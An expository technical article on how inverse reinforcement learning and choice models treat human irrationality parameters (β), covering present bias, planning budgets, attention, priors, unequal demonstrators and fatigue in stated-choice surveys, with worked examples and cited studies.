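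Her behaviour depends on whether she foresees this. A "naive" person expects to stick to her plan, while a "sophisticated" one knows that she won't exercise, so she doesn't buy. With β = 2, a naive person buys the membership 88% of the time and then exercises only 12% of the time. Suppose an observer assumes exponential discounting and knows that the fee is a cost. If she prefers going home to exercising, she gains nothing by paying the fee, so no positive β makes buying more likely than not. The observer's best option is to set β to 0 at the desk, which mistakes a systematic bias for noise. If the observer doesn't know that the fee is a cost, they may conclude that she enjoys buying memberships.

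*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model that infers preferences, biases and noise together. In one example, someone sets off toward a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. The model has two main explanations: either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and values the café more, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts once they are close. In another, she eats at a doughnut shop on two outings and at the café on one. The model assigns a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, and this probability rises as the prior probability of high noise falls. A version of the model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and attributes the café visit to noise.

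Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people two episodes suggesting that the character preferred the café, followed by either the path past the doughnut shop or a longer route that avoided it. People rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the path past the shop, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the longer route. This shows that the model's inferences resemble people's, but not that they are correct, since the character had no real preferences to check them against.

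An observer can separate present bias from changing noise by offering the same two options at different delays, in random order. Under present bias, the preference reverses when the tempting option comes close, whether that happens early or late in the session. When only β changes, the log-odds move toward or away from zero over the session but never change sign. A long detour around the doughnut shop is weaker evidence of present bias, because someone who expects to make random mistakes may also avoid places where mistakes do more harm. Observing the person when the detour is closed would help, because a tempted person tends to stop at the shop, while a noisy one makes mistakes in other directions too.

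Knowing that a person discounts hyperbolically still leaves her reward ambiguous. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of a naive or sophisticated person determines her reward only up to a form of potential shaping adapted to her way of planning. This has a practical cost. In nearly all environments where every run ends after a limited number of steps, some other reward function fits her behaviour equally well but implies a different best plan for someone who discounts exponentially, unless the two kinds of discounting treat the first step of delay alike. The gym example shows how this can happen. The following reward functions produce the same behaviour in a naive person at every β:

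| Reward function | Buy | Exercise | Go home from the gym | Benefits | Undiscounted total for exercising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −16 | 0 | 30 | 13 |
| Alternative | 14 | −46 | −30 | 30 | −2 |

In both cases, the plan is worth 1 at the desk, and once she is at the gym, exercising is worth 1 less than going home. But a helper who wants to ignore the delay should encourage her to exercise under the original reward function and tell her to stay away from the gym under the alternative. A free trial that required signing up one step in advance would distinguish the two reward functions. Without the purchase, signing up is worth 2 under the original and −13 under the alternative, so she would probably accept only under the original.

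Ignoring such biases can also affect ordinary IRL. *Investigating Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Behavior* applied maximum entropy IRL to simulated people whose plans were inconsistent over time, and found that every bias it tested considerably affected the inferred rewards.

### Decisions that become harder

A person may be equally reliable throughout but face harder decisions later. Suppose the commuter chooses at β = 2 at simple junctions and β = 0.5 at confusing ones, and her options always differ in value by 1. In her first week, 90% of the junctions are simple, and in her second only 10% are. An observer who fits one β to each week will estimate about 1.8 for the first and 0.6 for the second, although she chose as well as before at each kind of junction.

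Lerner allows for this by letting β depend on the state. In his model, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of Σ_s β(s) r(s), where s ranges over the places on the route. Both β(s) and r(s) are weighted sums of features of the place, such as how crowded it is. If both use the same features, swapping the two sets of weights doesn't change the probability of any route. An observer therefore can't tell from one person's behaviour which set describes what she wants and which describes how reliable she is.

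Lerner's solution is to observe several people who have the same reward but differ in reliability, so the weights they share must belong to the reward. Several sessions with one person could also work, but only if her wants stay fixed between sessions, which may be what the observer is trying to find out. Lerner reports recovering both sets of weights from simulated routes in a small grid world, but he searched only a discrete set of values and did not compile rigorous results.

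*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) argues that even a flexible use of the Boltzmann formula misses part of the problem. Its example is someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. She goes to the orange star when the route to it is easy to find, but goes to the blue star when that route takes more searching, even though it isn't any longer. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicts no change, because in it the probability of a choice depends on the choice's value and not on how hard that value is to work out.

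Their model instead gives each person a "budget", the number of planning steps she takes before acting on her best answer so far. The observer does not know the budget, so the observer calculates the probability of her choice under each possible budget and averages the results. This takes little computation for planning methods that improve their answer step by step, because one long run also produces the answers for all the shorter budgets.

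Jacob and colleagues first tested this on five simulated people with budgets from 1 to 20 steps, who moved through a maze toward one of five exits. Their model predicted 44% of the next moves correctly, and a Boltzmann model predicted 20%. Their model also recovered the budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model's fitted β hardly differed between people. But they had generated the data with their own model, which gave it a large advantage.

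The gains were much smaller with real people. In a game where one player describes a colour and another picks it out, the budget model and the Boltzmann model identified the intended colour about equally often (84.0% and 83.9% with players grouped by skill). In chess, with players grouped by rating, the budget model predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for a search model that varied a different parameter. But the inferred budgets were larger for stronger players and for games that allowed more time per move, as one would expect if they measure planning.

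An observer can distinguish a smaller budget from lower overall reliability by comparing easy and hard searches between the same goals, keeping the lengths of the best routes equal. If the log-odds of the person's choices shrink by the same factor in both, her β has probably fallen. If she gets worse only at the hard searches, a shrinking budget is more likely. Repeating some early tasks late in the session will show whether she only seems to get worse because her later tasks are harder. A hint about the first move is another check, because it should help someone who couldn't find the route much more than someone who found it but chose carelessly.

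### Attention that differs between features

So far, each choice has had a single β, but a person can attend closely to one aspect of a choice and neglect another. For example, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and pays little attention to how close it passes to a laptop, even though she wants the robot to keep away from the laptop.

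They replace β with a vector that has one entry for each feature, so that the probability of a trajectory τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ_i β_i θ_i φ_i(τ)),

where φ_i(τ) measures feature i along the trajectory, θ_i is how much the person cares about it, and β_i is how reliably she acts on it. If she neglects the laptop completely, its β_i is 0 and every value of θ_i fits equally well. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it.

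The common-factor test can fail when attention to different features changes by different amounts. Suppose the commuter's choice of route depends on scenery and her choice of café on price. If her attention to scenery halves while her attention to price stays the same, her log-odds go from 2 and 1 to 1 and 1, although what she wants hasn't changed. With enough data, Swait and Louviere's first step would then point to a change in taste. Her preference can even reverse. If scenery contributes 3 to the log-odds for the river and the longer walk contributes −1, she prefers the river. If her attention to scenery falls to a quarter, the total becomes 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, and she slightly favours the road. When every β_i can change freely, shifts in attention can produce the same choices as any change in the reward weights that keeps their signs the same and gives no weight to features that had none.

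Merker and colleagues try to resolve this by directing the person's attention. Their robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, which suggests that the person was not controlling them. It then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. The method assumes that θ stays the same but uses separate β vectors before and after the prompt. Before the prompt, β_i is low for the neglected feature and high for the others, and afterwards these values are reversed. The researchers choose the low and high values using simulated feedback, so the method does not measure how much a real person's attention changed.

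They tested the prompt with twelve people who moved a real robot arm by hand. Each person gave demonstrations in three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot perform the task, and after hearing which feature the robot was unsure about. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale, while the other two conditions made it worse by 0.018 and 0.016. But the gain depended on the assumed change in β. When the researchers weighted all features equally in every demonstration, naming the feature also made the learned reward worse, by 0.017. When they applied the uneven weights in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant.

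The prompt changed how people behaved. They mostly reported concentrating on the feature the robot had named, and their demonstrations varied more in the other features. But the study could not show whether the method distinguishes neglect from indifference, because the researchers had told everyone to care about all four features. A prompt may also suggest to an indifferent person that a feature ought to matter. Merker and colleagues propose that the robot ask whether the person cares about the feature before requesting more demonstrations. Removing the prompt later would provide another check. If she still wants the robot to avoid the laptop but demonstrates this less consistently, her attention has probably lapsed again. Their model can't yet follow such lapses within a session, because it assumes that attention stays constant within each set of demonstrations.

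## Choosing a prior for the noise level

An observer who gives every feature or every moment its own β has more unknowns than the choices can determine. Most observers therefore use one β per person, or one per type of feedback, and must choose its value.

### Default, calibrated, fitted and averaged values

The easiest option is to set β to the default of 1, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes as common practice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still treats a fixed β as standard, but proposes one that varies with the expected reliability of each judgement. Only the product of β and the reward affects choices, so changing the units of the reward changes the reliability that the default implies.

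Calibration replaces the default with a measurement. The observer gives the person a task with a known reward r′, records her choices c_1, …, c_n from the option sets C_1, …, C_n, and takes the β that makes them most probable:

β̂ = argmax_β Σ_i [β r′(c_i) − log Σ_{c ∈ C_i} exp(β r′(c))].

If two routes differ by 1 in reward, the estimate of β is the logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong choices, so 17 correct choices out of 20 give log(17/3) = 1.73. In a calibration this short, someone with β = 2 has an 8% chance of getting all 20 right, which would make the estimate infinite.

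If the reward is unknown, the observer can use joint maximum likelihood, which finds the reward function and β that together make the record most probable. This method still needs a convention for the size of the reward, and it returns only the best pair, without showing how many others fit nearly as well. If a commuter has turned right three times in a row, the best pair is a preference for the road on the right and an infinite β, which implies that she could never make a mistake.

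An observer who doesn't want to commit to one value can put a prior p(β) on it and average:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) ∫ P(choices | R, β) p(β) dβ.

In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) computed this average by sampling. Their algorithm repeatedly proposes a reward function and a β from the priors, then keeps either the proposal or the previous pair, depending largely on how well each explains the record. After 10,000 rounds, the retained pairs approximate the posterior. They tested it on simulated demonstrators in random mazes and other random decision problems. The best policy for the inferred reward outperformed the demonstrator, even when the demonstrator was nearly perfect, while three older methods generally did not. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of averaging, because the simulated demonstrators followed exactly the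 choice model that the algorithm assumed and the methods differed in more than their treatment of β.

### How averaging tempers surprising choices

Suppose the commuter has said she loves the river, so the observer starts with a probability of 0.95 that she prefers it by 1 and 0.05 that she prefers the road by 1. The commuter then turns right several mornings in a row. The table gives the observer's probability that she prefers the river. The last column averages over β values of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, all equally likely beforehand.

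| Right turns in a row | Assuming β = 1 | Assuming β = 2 | Averaging over β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.0009 | 0.21 |

With β fixed at 2, every right turn divides the odds for the river by 7.4. Averaging over β allows for the possibility that she is careless, which fixing β at 2 rules out. The first right turn then divides the odds by 3.1, and the third by only 2.2. If she prefers the river, the first right turn was a slip, which suggests that her β is low and makes further slips less surprising. After three right turns, the average β under the river hypothesis has fallen from 1.55 to 0.45.

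*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes another safeguard: assuming that people follow the Boltzmann model in 90% of cases and choose at random in the rest. With two options, every choice then has a probability of at least 5%, so no single turn can shift the odds by more than a factor of 19. Each repeated slip still multiplies the odds by its full factor, because the assumed reliability doesn't fall as slips accumulate.

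### The shape of the prior

A prior that is flat in β gives equal probability to intervals of equal width, so β is as likely to lie between 8 and 9 as between 0 and 1. If the prior is flat in log β instead, intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio get equal probability, so β is as likely to lie between 0.5 and 1 as between 2 and 4. The density of log β equals β times the density of β, so a prior that is flat in β gives each doubling of β twice the probability of the doubling before it.

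Neither a prior flat in β nor one flat in log β is neutral, but the latter stays flat when the units of reward change. Measuring rewards in pence instead of pounds divides β by 100, which only shifts log β by a constant. This prior is also flat in the logarithm of the temperature, 1/β. It needs lower and upper limits on β, because its total probability would otherwise be infinite.

An observer can approximate it with a grid like the one above, where each value is double the last and a sum replaces the integral. A log-normal prior gives log β a bell curve, so very small and very large values gradually become less probable. A gamma prior has a density proportional to β^(k−1) exp(−λβ), where k sets the shape and λ sets how fast large values become improbable. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis set both to 1, so the mean is 1, the density is highest at β = 0, and β has a 5% chance of exceeding 3.

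The next table repeats the case of three right turns in a row with different priors.

| Prior on β | Prior probability that β < 1 | Probability that she prefers the river |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in β, 0 to 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Flat in β, 0 to 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Flat in log β, 0.1 to 10 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Flat in log β, 0.01 to 100 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Log-normal, median 1, standard deviation of log β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
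| Gamma, k = λ = 1 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

An observer who chose the flat prior out of caution would end up nearly as sure that the commuter prefers the road as one who fixed β at 2, and possibly surer. A preference for the road explains three right turns well at any large β, whereas a preference for the river explains them only if β is small, which a flat prior makes unlikely. Raising the prior's upper limit from 10 to 100 makes this bias worse, though nobody would think of that change as a claim about the commuter. The prior's shape matters less once a long record includes some mistakes, because mistakes rule out very large values of β, which a record without mistakes can't do.

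When several people give evidence, the observer can learn the prior from them. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) uses a hierarchical prior, in which each demonstrator's β comes from a common gamma distribution with unknown k and λ. If the commuter's neighbours all chose at β near 2, her three right turns are strong evidence of what she prefers. If the neighbours ranged from 0.25 to 4, the observer has to allow for the possibility that she is careless. The rewards in this model always sum to 1, to keep their size separate from β. Later models extend the idea from one β per person to a prior over a whole noise path.

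Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also call the Boltzmann form "rather awkward and hard to justify". They instead put a prior on how much reward the person's behaviour loses compared with the best possible behaviour. This prior may be easier to elicit, because an expert can say that a driver rarely loses more than five minutes a day but will have no opinion on whether β should be 3.

### Does fitting β help?

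Ghosal and colleagues compared default, fitted and true values of β in grid worlds of ten by ten tiles in four colours. A reward function gave each colour a value, and the four values had a norm of 1. A simulated person gave demonstrations, compared pairs of routes, or chose the step at which a robot should stop on its planned route (an "e-stop"). The observer fitted β from five pieces of feedback for each of four known reward functions, then inferred a new reward function from five more pieces. The main measure was regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that a robot loses by following the inferred reward.

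For people who really were Boltzmann choosers, the fitted β was off by only 0.05 to 0.06 on average, so it is no surprise that it did as well as the true value. The harder test used three systematic biases:

- **Myopia:** the person discounts later rewards too heavily.
- **Extremal bias:** she judges a route mainly by its most intense reward.
- **Optimism or pessimism:** she overestimates the chance of good or bad outcomes.

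When these people gave demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias but not for optimism. For someone with both myopia and extremal bias, regret fell from 0.37 with β fixed at 1 to 0.11 with a fitted β, compared with 0.05 for an observer who knew the exact biases. Fitting β also helped when myopic people gave comparisons, but it made little difference when they gave e-stops.

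Ghosal and colleagues examined why calibration sometimes fails. Under optimism, the best-fitting β varied between reward functions, so a value from the calibration task didn't transfer to the real task. Under extreme myopia, β did transfer and the Boltzmann model matched the behaviour closely, but the observer still inferred the reward poorly because nearly all the candidate rewards fitted equally well.

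The researchers also ran a study with seven people, who were shown the reward function and asked to follow it. Participants gave demonstrations by steering with arrow keys at six steps a second, and they kept moving if they pressed nothing. They had unlimited time for comparisons. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, and the researchers tested each function with a β fitted on the other four, which made 35 trials. Fitting β worked better than using the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was clearest when an algorithm chose which type of feedback to request (p = 0.0001).

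Thirty-five trials from seven people are not independent, so a test that treats them as independent overstates the evidence. Everyone also gave all 25 demonstrations before the 25 comparisons. Practice with the grid may have made the comparisons more reliable, or tiredness may have made them less reliable. A single β per type of feedback cannot separate either effect from the difficulty of the task.

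In the simulations, the observer learned more from demonstrations than from comparisons when β was high, but less when β was low, even if the person was equally reliable at both. A noisy demonstrator can take many routes that reveal little, whereas a comparison can limit her to two informative options. An algorithm with the wrong β may therefore keep asking for the wrong kind of feedback, which would explain the result for the choosing algorithm.

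### Why overestimating β usually costs more

Suppose a commuter has a true β of 1 and a value difference of 1. An observer who initially considers both preferences equally likely sees her make one turn. We can score the observer by the negative logarithm of the probability they then give to her true preference, averaged over the turns she might make, where a lower score is better.

| Assumed β | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
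|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average penalty | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 1.09 |

Halving the assumed β adds 0.03 to the penalty, and doubling it adds 0.08. At β = 4 the observer does worse than at β = 0, where they ignore the turn. An observer who assumes too low a β loses at most what they would have learned from the turn, but the loss from assuming too high a β has no such limit, because they then treat a mistake as near proof of the wrong preference.

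Ghosal and colleagues make this argument more generally. If a person picks an option worth d less than the best one, the probability of that choice under her true reward is at most exp(−β̂d), where β̂ is the assumed value, so this bound shrinks exponentially as β̂ grows. They recommend underestimating β rather than overestimating it when no good estimate is available. In their simulations of myopic demonstrators, lowering the default β̂ from 1 to 0.5 brought the results closer to those from a fitted β, and raising it to 5 made them worse.

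They also argue that assuming a low β does no harm when the person never errs, because her true reward then always has the highest likelihood. This step doesn't hold in general, since the proof drops the sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. Suppose three routes are worth 1, 0.9 and 0 to her, and she takes the first. At β = 1, that choice has a probability of 0.44 under the true values, but 0.58 under values of 1, 0 and 0. An observer who assumes a low β will therefore overestimate how much she dislikes the alternatives if she never makes a mistake.

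Their own results show two other problems with a low β. Underestimating β hardly affected regret, but it increased the error in the inferred reward values, which matters if you want to know how strong a preference is. It also led to worse choices of questions. In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for e-stops and 10 for comparisons. An algorithm that used β = 1 for all three gave too little weight to comparisons, and this hurt its results mainly by affecting which questions it asked.

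Overestimates can be harmless when they affect only the choice of questions. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) presents a method that selects both which conversation to rate and who rates it. Adding random errors of up to 1, 2 or 3 to each rater's β during selection left the method's performance stable.

Theoretical results limit the asymmetry further. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that the Boltzmann model is robust to any error in β, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. These results assume that the observer knows the person's exact choice probabilities and does not fix the size of the reward in advance, so a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward. A wrong β does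 harm when the record of choices is short or the size of the reward is fixed, and both were true in Ghosal and colleagues' work. It also does harm when the observer assumes perfect choice, which is the limit of overestimating β. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that this assumption tolerates no misspecification.

### Pooling people of unequal skill

A single β can be too high for one person and too low for another in the same data. Suppose two commuters share a preference of size 1 for either the river route or the road. The careful commuter (β = 2) turns left, towards the river, on four mornings out of five, and the careless one (β = 0.25) turns right, towards the road, on nine mornings out of fourteen. An observer who assumes β = 1 for both counts nine lefts and ten rights and slightly favours the road. Weighting each person's turns by their own β gives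 log-odds of 2 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 5, or about 148 to 1, for the river.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate these differences from the demonstrations themselves. Their method, IRLEED, gives each demonstrator i a precision β_i and a bias b_i. All demonstrators share the true reward weights θ, but demonstrator i acts on

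r_i(s, a) = (θ + b_i) · f(s, a),

where f(s, a) lists the features of taking action a in state s. The precision covers random errors, and the bias covers consistent misjudgements of what is valuable.

IRLEED fits θ, b_i and β_i jointly by maximum likelihood. In each round, it predicts how often each demonstrator will encounter each feature and subtracts these predictions from the recorded amounts to get g_i. It then moves θ in the direction Σ_i β_i g_i, so more precise demonstrators have more influence on the shared reward. It moves b_i in the direction β_i g_i, and β_i in the direction (θ + b_i) · g_i. This means β_i falls when the predicted behavior earns more of the perceived reward than the recorded behavior did.

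Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that if every demonstrator contributes the same number of trajectories, ordinary maximum entropy IRL on the pooled data yields a policy that performs exactly as well as the average demonstrator. The proof concerns the noisy policy fitted to the data. A robot that takes the best action under the inferred reward may do better, as in Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's experiments.

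In grid worlds with five simulated demonstrators, IRLEED improved on pooled IRL by an average of 30.3% across 121 combinations of precision and bias. The gains were largest when demonstrators were precise but biased, a case that β alone cannot describe. In a simulated moon landing with imprecise and biased demonstrators, IRLEED reached 1.34 times the best demonstrator's score without further practice in the environment, while a method that pooled everyone reached 0.81 times that score. With clean data, the two methods performed about equally.

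The evidence from real people is more limited. For two Atari games, Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of a trained program with recordings of skilled human players. IRLEED did 17% better than the pooling method and 41% better than an earlier method that estimates expertise without modelling the environment. But the humans had scored higher than the program. The human data were hard to use because the recordings had different colours and sampling rates, so the experiment tests tolerance of mismatched sources more than tolerance of unequal skill.

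IRLEED is also not guaranteed to find the true reward, because adding any vector to θ and subtracting it from every b_i leaves all the predictions unchanged. Penalising large biases selects one of these solutions by convention, placing θ near the average of what the demonstrators appear to want. If every commuter overrates the river by 0.5, that error becomes part of the shared reward.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use no noise model in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They assume an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour, and keep only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit. In one test, each demonstrator knew a different shortcut through a grid. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to twenty, the shortfall of truly optimal behaviour under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to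 0.043. Under maximum entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. That baseline used β = 1 for everyone and had no bias terms, so the test provides little evidence about IRLEED. But Kim and colleagues also prove that a maximum entropy fit with a separate β for each person, set from their known skill, can still have a fixed error even when some mixture of the demonstrators comes arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour. No value of β describes someone who misses a shortcut every time because they don't know it.

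The method needs the limits in advance. If nobody knows them, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance. The observer still makes one assumption about skill per person. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) describes skill as the share of a demonstrator's behaviour that comes from an optimal policy, with the rest coming from a suboptimal policy common to all demonstrators. Like β_i in IRLEED, that share is a single number for each person's whole record, so it can't reflect a demonstrator's improvement halfway through.

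## Noise that rises or falls with practice and fatigue

An observer needs more than one value of β to model a demonstrator who improves halfway through her record. The values can come from a schedule, a formula that gives β_t from t, the choice's position in the record. Once the observer has fitted the formula's two or three constants, β_t depends only on t, not on what the demonstrator does along the way.

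A formula with two or three constants removes most of the freedom that makes an unrestricted noise path so hard to infer. If the formula is right, a long record can determine those constants, even with only one choice each morning.

### The common forms

| Schedule | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | β_t = β_1 + k(t − 1) | Each choice changes β by the same amount |
| Exponential | β_t = β_1 exp(k(t − 1)) | Each choice changes β by the same percentage |
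| Power | β_t = θ(t/10)^c | Each doubling of t changes β by the same percentage |
| Rise and fall | log β_t = a + bt − dt² | Practice helps until t = b/(2d), then fatigue outweighs it |
| Blocks | β_early, β_middle, β_late | β jumps between blocks and is constant within them |

In the power form, θ is the value of β at the tenth choice, and c sets the direction and speed of the change. Suppose θ = 1 and the commuter's two routes differ in value by 1. At choice 10, she takes the better route with probability 0.73. If c = 0.5, β doubles by choice 40, because (40/10)^0.5 = 2, and this probability rises to 0.88. If c = −0.5, β halves by choice 40 and the probability falls to 0.62.

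The factor by which β changes between two choices depends only on the ratio of their numbers. With c = 0.5, β doubles between choices 1 and 4, and also between choices 40 and 160. This suits practice, where the first few attempts usually teach the most. It suits fatigue badly, because with c = −0.5 the commuter would lose half her reliability between her first choice and her fourth, when she has hardly started.

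The next table compares three schedules. Each has β = 1 at choice 10, and by choice 40 β is 2 in the rising case and 0.5 in the falling case.

| Schedule | Rising: β at choice 1 | Rising: β at choice 100 | Falling: β at choice 1 | Falling: β at choice 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.70 | 4.0 | 1.15 | −0.50 |
| Exponential | 0.81 | 8.0 | 1.23 | 0.13 |
| Power | 0.32 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.32 |

Between choices 10 and 40, the three schedules are almost impossible to tell apart. At choice 25, the rising schedules put her accuracy between 0.80 and 0.83. Outside that range of choices they differ widely, and the falling line goes below zero after choice 70, which would mean she prefers the worse route. A linear schedule for fatigue therefore needs a floor.

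Economists often call the rise-and-fall pattern U-shaped because they plot noise, which falls and then rises. With b = 0.18 and d = 0.01, β nearly doubles by the ninth choice, but by the sixteenth it is only 16% above its starting value. An observer who compared only the first and last choices, or fitted a straight line, would find little change.

None of these formulas fixes the scale of the reward. Under the power form, the log-odds at choice t are θΔ(t/10)^c, where Δ is the value difference, so we can infer c and the product θΔ from the record, but not θ by itself.

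### A power schedule in a learning task

Psychologists use the power form to model people learning which of two options gives the larger reward. Jepma, Schaaf and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents*, gave 35 adults and 25 adolescents aged 12 to 15 pairs of options that yielded varying numbers of points. The average rewards in a pair differed by 10 or 20 points, and participants got a new pair after every twenty choices. The researchers fitted four models of how people learn the rewards, each once with a constant β and once with a power schedule.

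The schedule improved the fit of every learning model in both age groups, as measured by the deviance information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The criterion fell from 3,962 to 3,513 for the adults' best learning model and from 3,996 to 3,866 for the adolescents' best. The estimate of c was positive in both groups, so β rose over the twenty choices.

Jepma and colleagues warn that a rising β can be interpreted in two ways. People may explore less once they know which option is better, or the learning model may predict late choices better than early ones. Early predictions rely on guesses about what each person concluded from a handful of payouts, and every wrong guess makes that person's choices look noisier. The count t also restarts with each new pair, so the schedule describes growing familiarity with two options and would miss fatigue that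 built up over the whole session of 160 choices.

### How choice surveys estimate β_t

Most of the evidence on practice and fatigue comes from stated choice surveys, in which economists ask people to choose repeatedly between hypothetical options, such as a fast toll road and a slow free one. "Scale" in this literature plays the part of β. If x_j lists the attributes of option j and w holds the taste weights, a respondent picks j in task t with probability

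P_t(j) = exp(β_t w · x_j) / Σ_k exp(β_t w · x_k), with β_1 = 1.

The analyst estimates w and all the later values of β_t together, by maximum likelihood. Each respondent makes only one choice at each t, but pooling the choices of hundreds of respondents lets the analyst estimate a free value for every task and look for a pattern, instead of assuming a formula. To test whether β changes, the analyst compares the fit with that of a model in which β_t is always 1, much as in the second step of Swait and Louviere's test.

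Task order has to vary randomly between respondents so that the analyst doesn't mistake a run of harder tasks for fatigue.

### Do respondents tire?

Bradley and Daly (1994), in *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue*, found that respondents' choices became noisier as a survey went on, with β falling significantly. Each respondent answered up to sixteen two-option questions, thirteen on average. Researchers have cited the result ever since as a reason to keep surveys short.

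Eighteen years later, Daly helped re-examine it. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, analysed five travel surveys from four countries, divided into nine samples, all with randomised task order. They estimated each β_t twice, first with a plain logit, in which everyone has the same taste weights, and then with a mixed logit, in which each respondent has her own weights, drawn from an estimated distribution. The table shows β at the last task as a multiple of β at the first.

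| Sample | People | Tasks | Plain logit | Mixed logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta toll road, sample 1 | 1,563 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Atlanta toll road, sample 2 | 1,146 | 8 | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| Atlanta toll road, sample 3 | 1,110 | 8 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Danish commuters | 472 | 8 | 1.21 | 2.91 |
| Danish non-commuters | 1,725 | 8 | 0.61 | 1.97 |
| British rail travel and safety | 397 | 15 | 1.61 | 0.87 |
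| Sydney commuters | 237 | 16 | 1.34 | 1.78 |
| Sydney non-commuters | 205 | 16 | 1.09 | 1.68 |
| Commuters in a second Australian city | 304 | 16 | 1.31 | 1.71 |

Of these eighteen values, five are significantly above 1 at the 5% level and only one is significantly below it. The low value, for Danish non-commuters under the plain logit, probably has little to do with fatigue. Hess and colleagues traced it to the first task, in which unusually many people chose the option on the left. The model multiplies this preference for the left by the same β as everything else, so a strong preference made the first task look exceptionally reliable and the later ones less so.

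The samples provide little evidence of a general decline in β, but they don't rule out fatigue. In the mixed logit, β among Sydney non-commuters reached 2.53 times its starting value at the seventh task and finished at 1.68 times. In the second Australian city, it reached 2.59 times its starting value at the ninth task and finished at 1.71 times. The estimates fluctuate from task to task, so these late declines may be due to chance. But Hess and colleagues compared each task only with the first, so they could not detect fatigue that reversed only part of an earlier gain.

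Some of the earlier studies they review do report reliability rising and then falling. Caussade and colleagues found that route choices became more reliable over the first nine tasks and less so afterwards, and Brazell and Louviere saw a similar pattern in a survey with 96 tasks. But Bateman and colleagues found the most reliable answers in the last of sixteen tasks, and Adamowicz and colleagues found no change over eight tasks.

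Whether people answer by post or online may also matter. Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, surveyed one group about high-speed internet service by post and another online. The postal group stayed consistent throughout, while the quality of the online group's answers declined. The medium may not be the whole reason, since the groups were made up of different people and the British sample in the table also answered online without any clear decline.

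Hess and colleagues point to the survey's design to explain why Bradley and Daly found such a clear fall. The survey drew nine options for each respondent and paired them at random until the answers implied a full ranking. Respondents therefore saw the same options repeatedly and may have grown bored.

Because the number of questions depended on the answers, the people still answering at question sixteen may also have differed from those who had finished. Suppose half the respondents choose at β = 2 and need ten questions, while the other half choose at β = 0.5 and need sixteen. If the value difference is always 1, a model that pools them will estimate β at about 1.1 for the first ten questions and 0.5 for the last six, even though no respondent's β has changed.

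### More than β changes

Using a schedule for β means assuming that practice and fatigue multiply all the taste weights by the same factor. Hess and colleagues tested this assumption by fitting a plain logit with separate weights for every task. In eight of the nine samples, the separate weights fitted significantly better than a changing β alone.

Part of the difference came from habits unrelated to travel preferences, such as the Danes' tendency to choose the left-hand option, which faded after the first task. In other samples, the weights people gave to the attributes also changed. The third Atlanta sample became more sensitive to tolls and travel time, even after the researchers divided out the change in β. An observer who measured only the rise in overall reliability would have missed this. The researchers suggest that people may have been discovering their preferences during the tasks.

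Many economists mainly want to know how much money people would give up for a shorter journey. This value is a ratio of taste weights, so β cancels out and changes in β should have little effect on it. For Danish commuters, the estimated value of an hour of travel time was 55.5 kroner with a constant β and 53.4 kroner with a separate β for each task. Neither this difference nor those in the other samples were significant. The significance test was weak because it treated two estimates from the same answers as independent, but most of the differences were also small. Hess and colleagues therefore advise testing for changes in β but leaving them out of the final model.

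### Whose β is it?

A curve fitted to the pooled answers of hundreds of people can rise or fall when no individual's β does. If half the people improve while the other half tire, the pooled β may stay flat.

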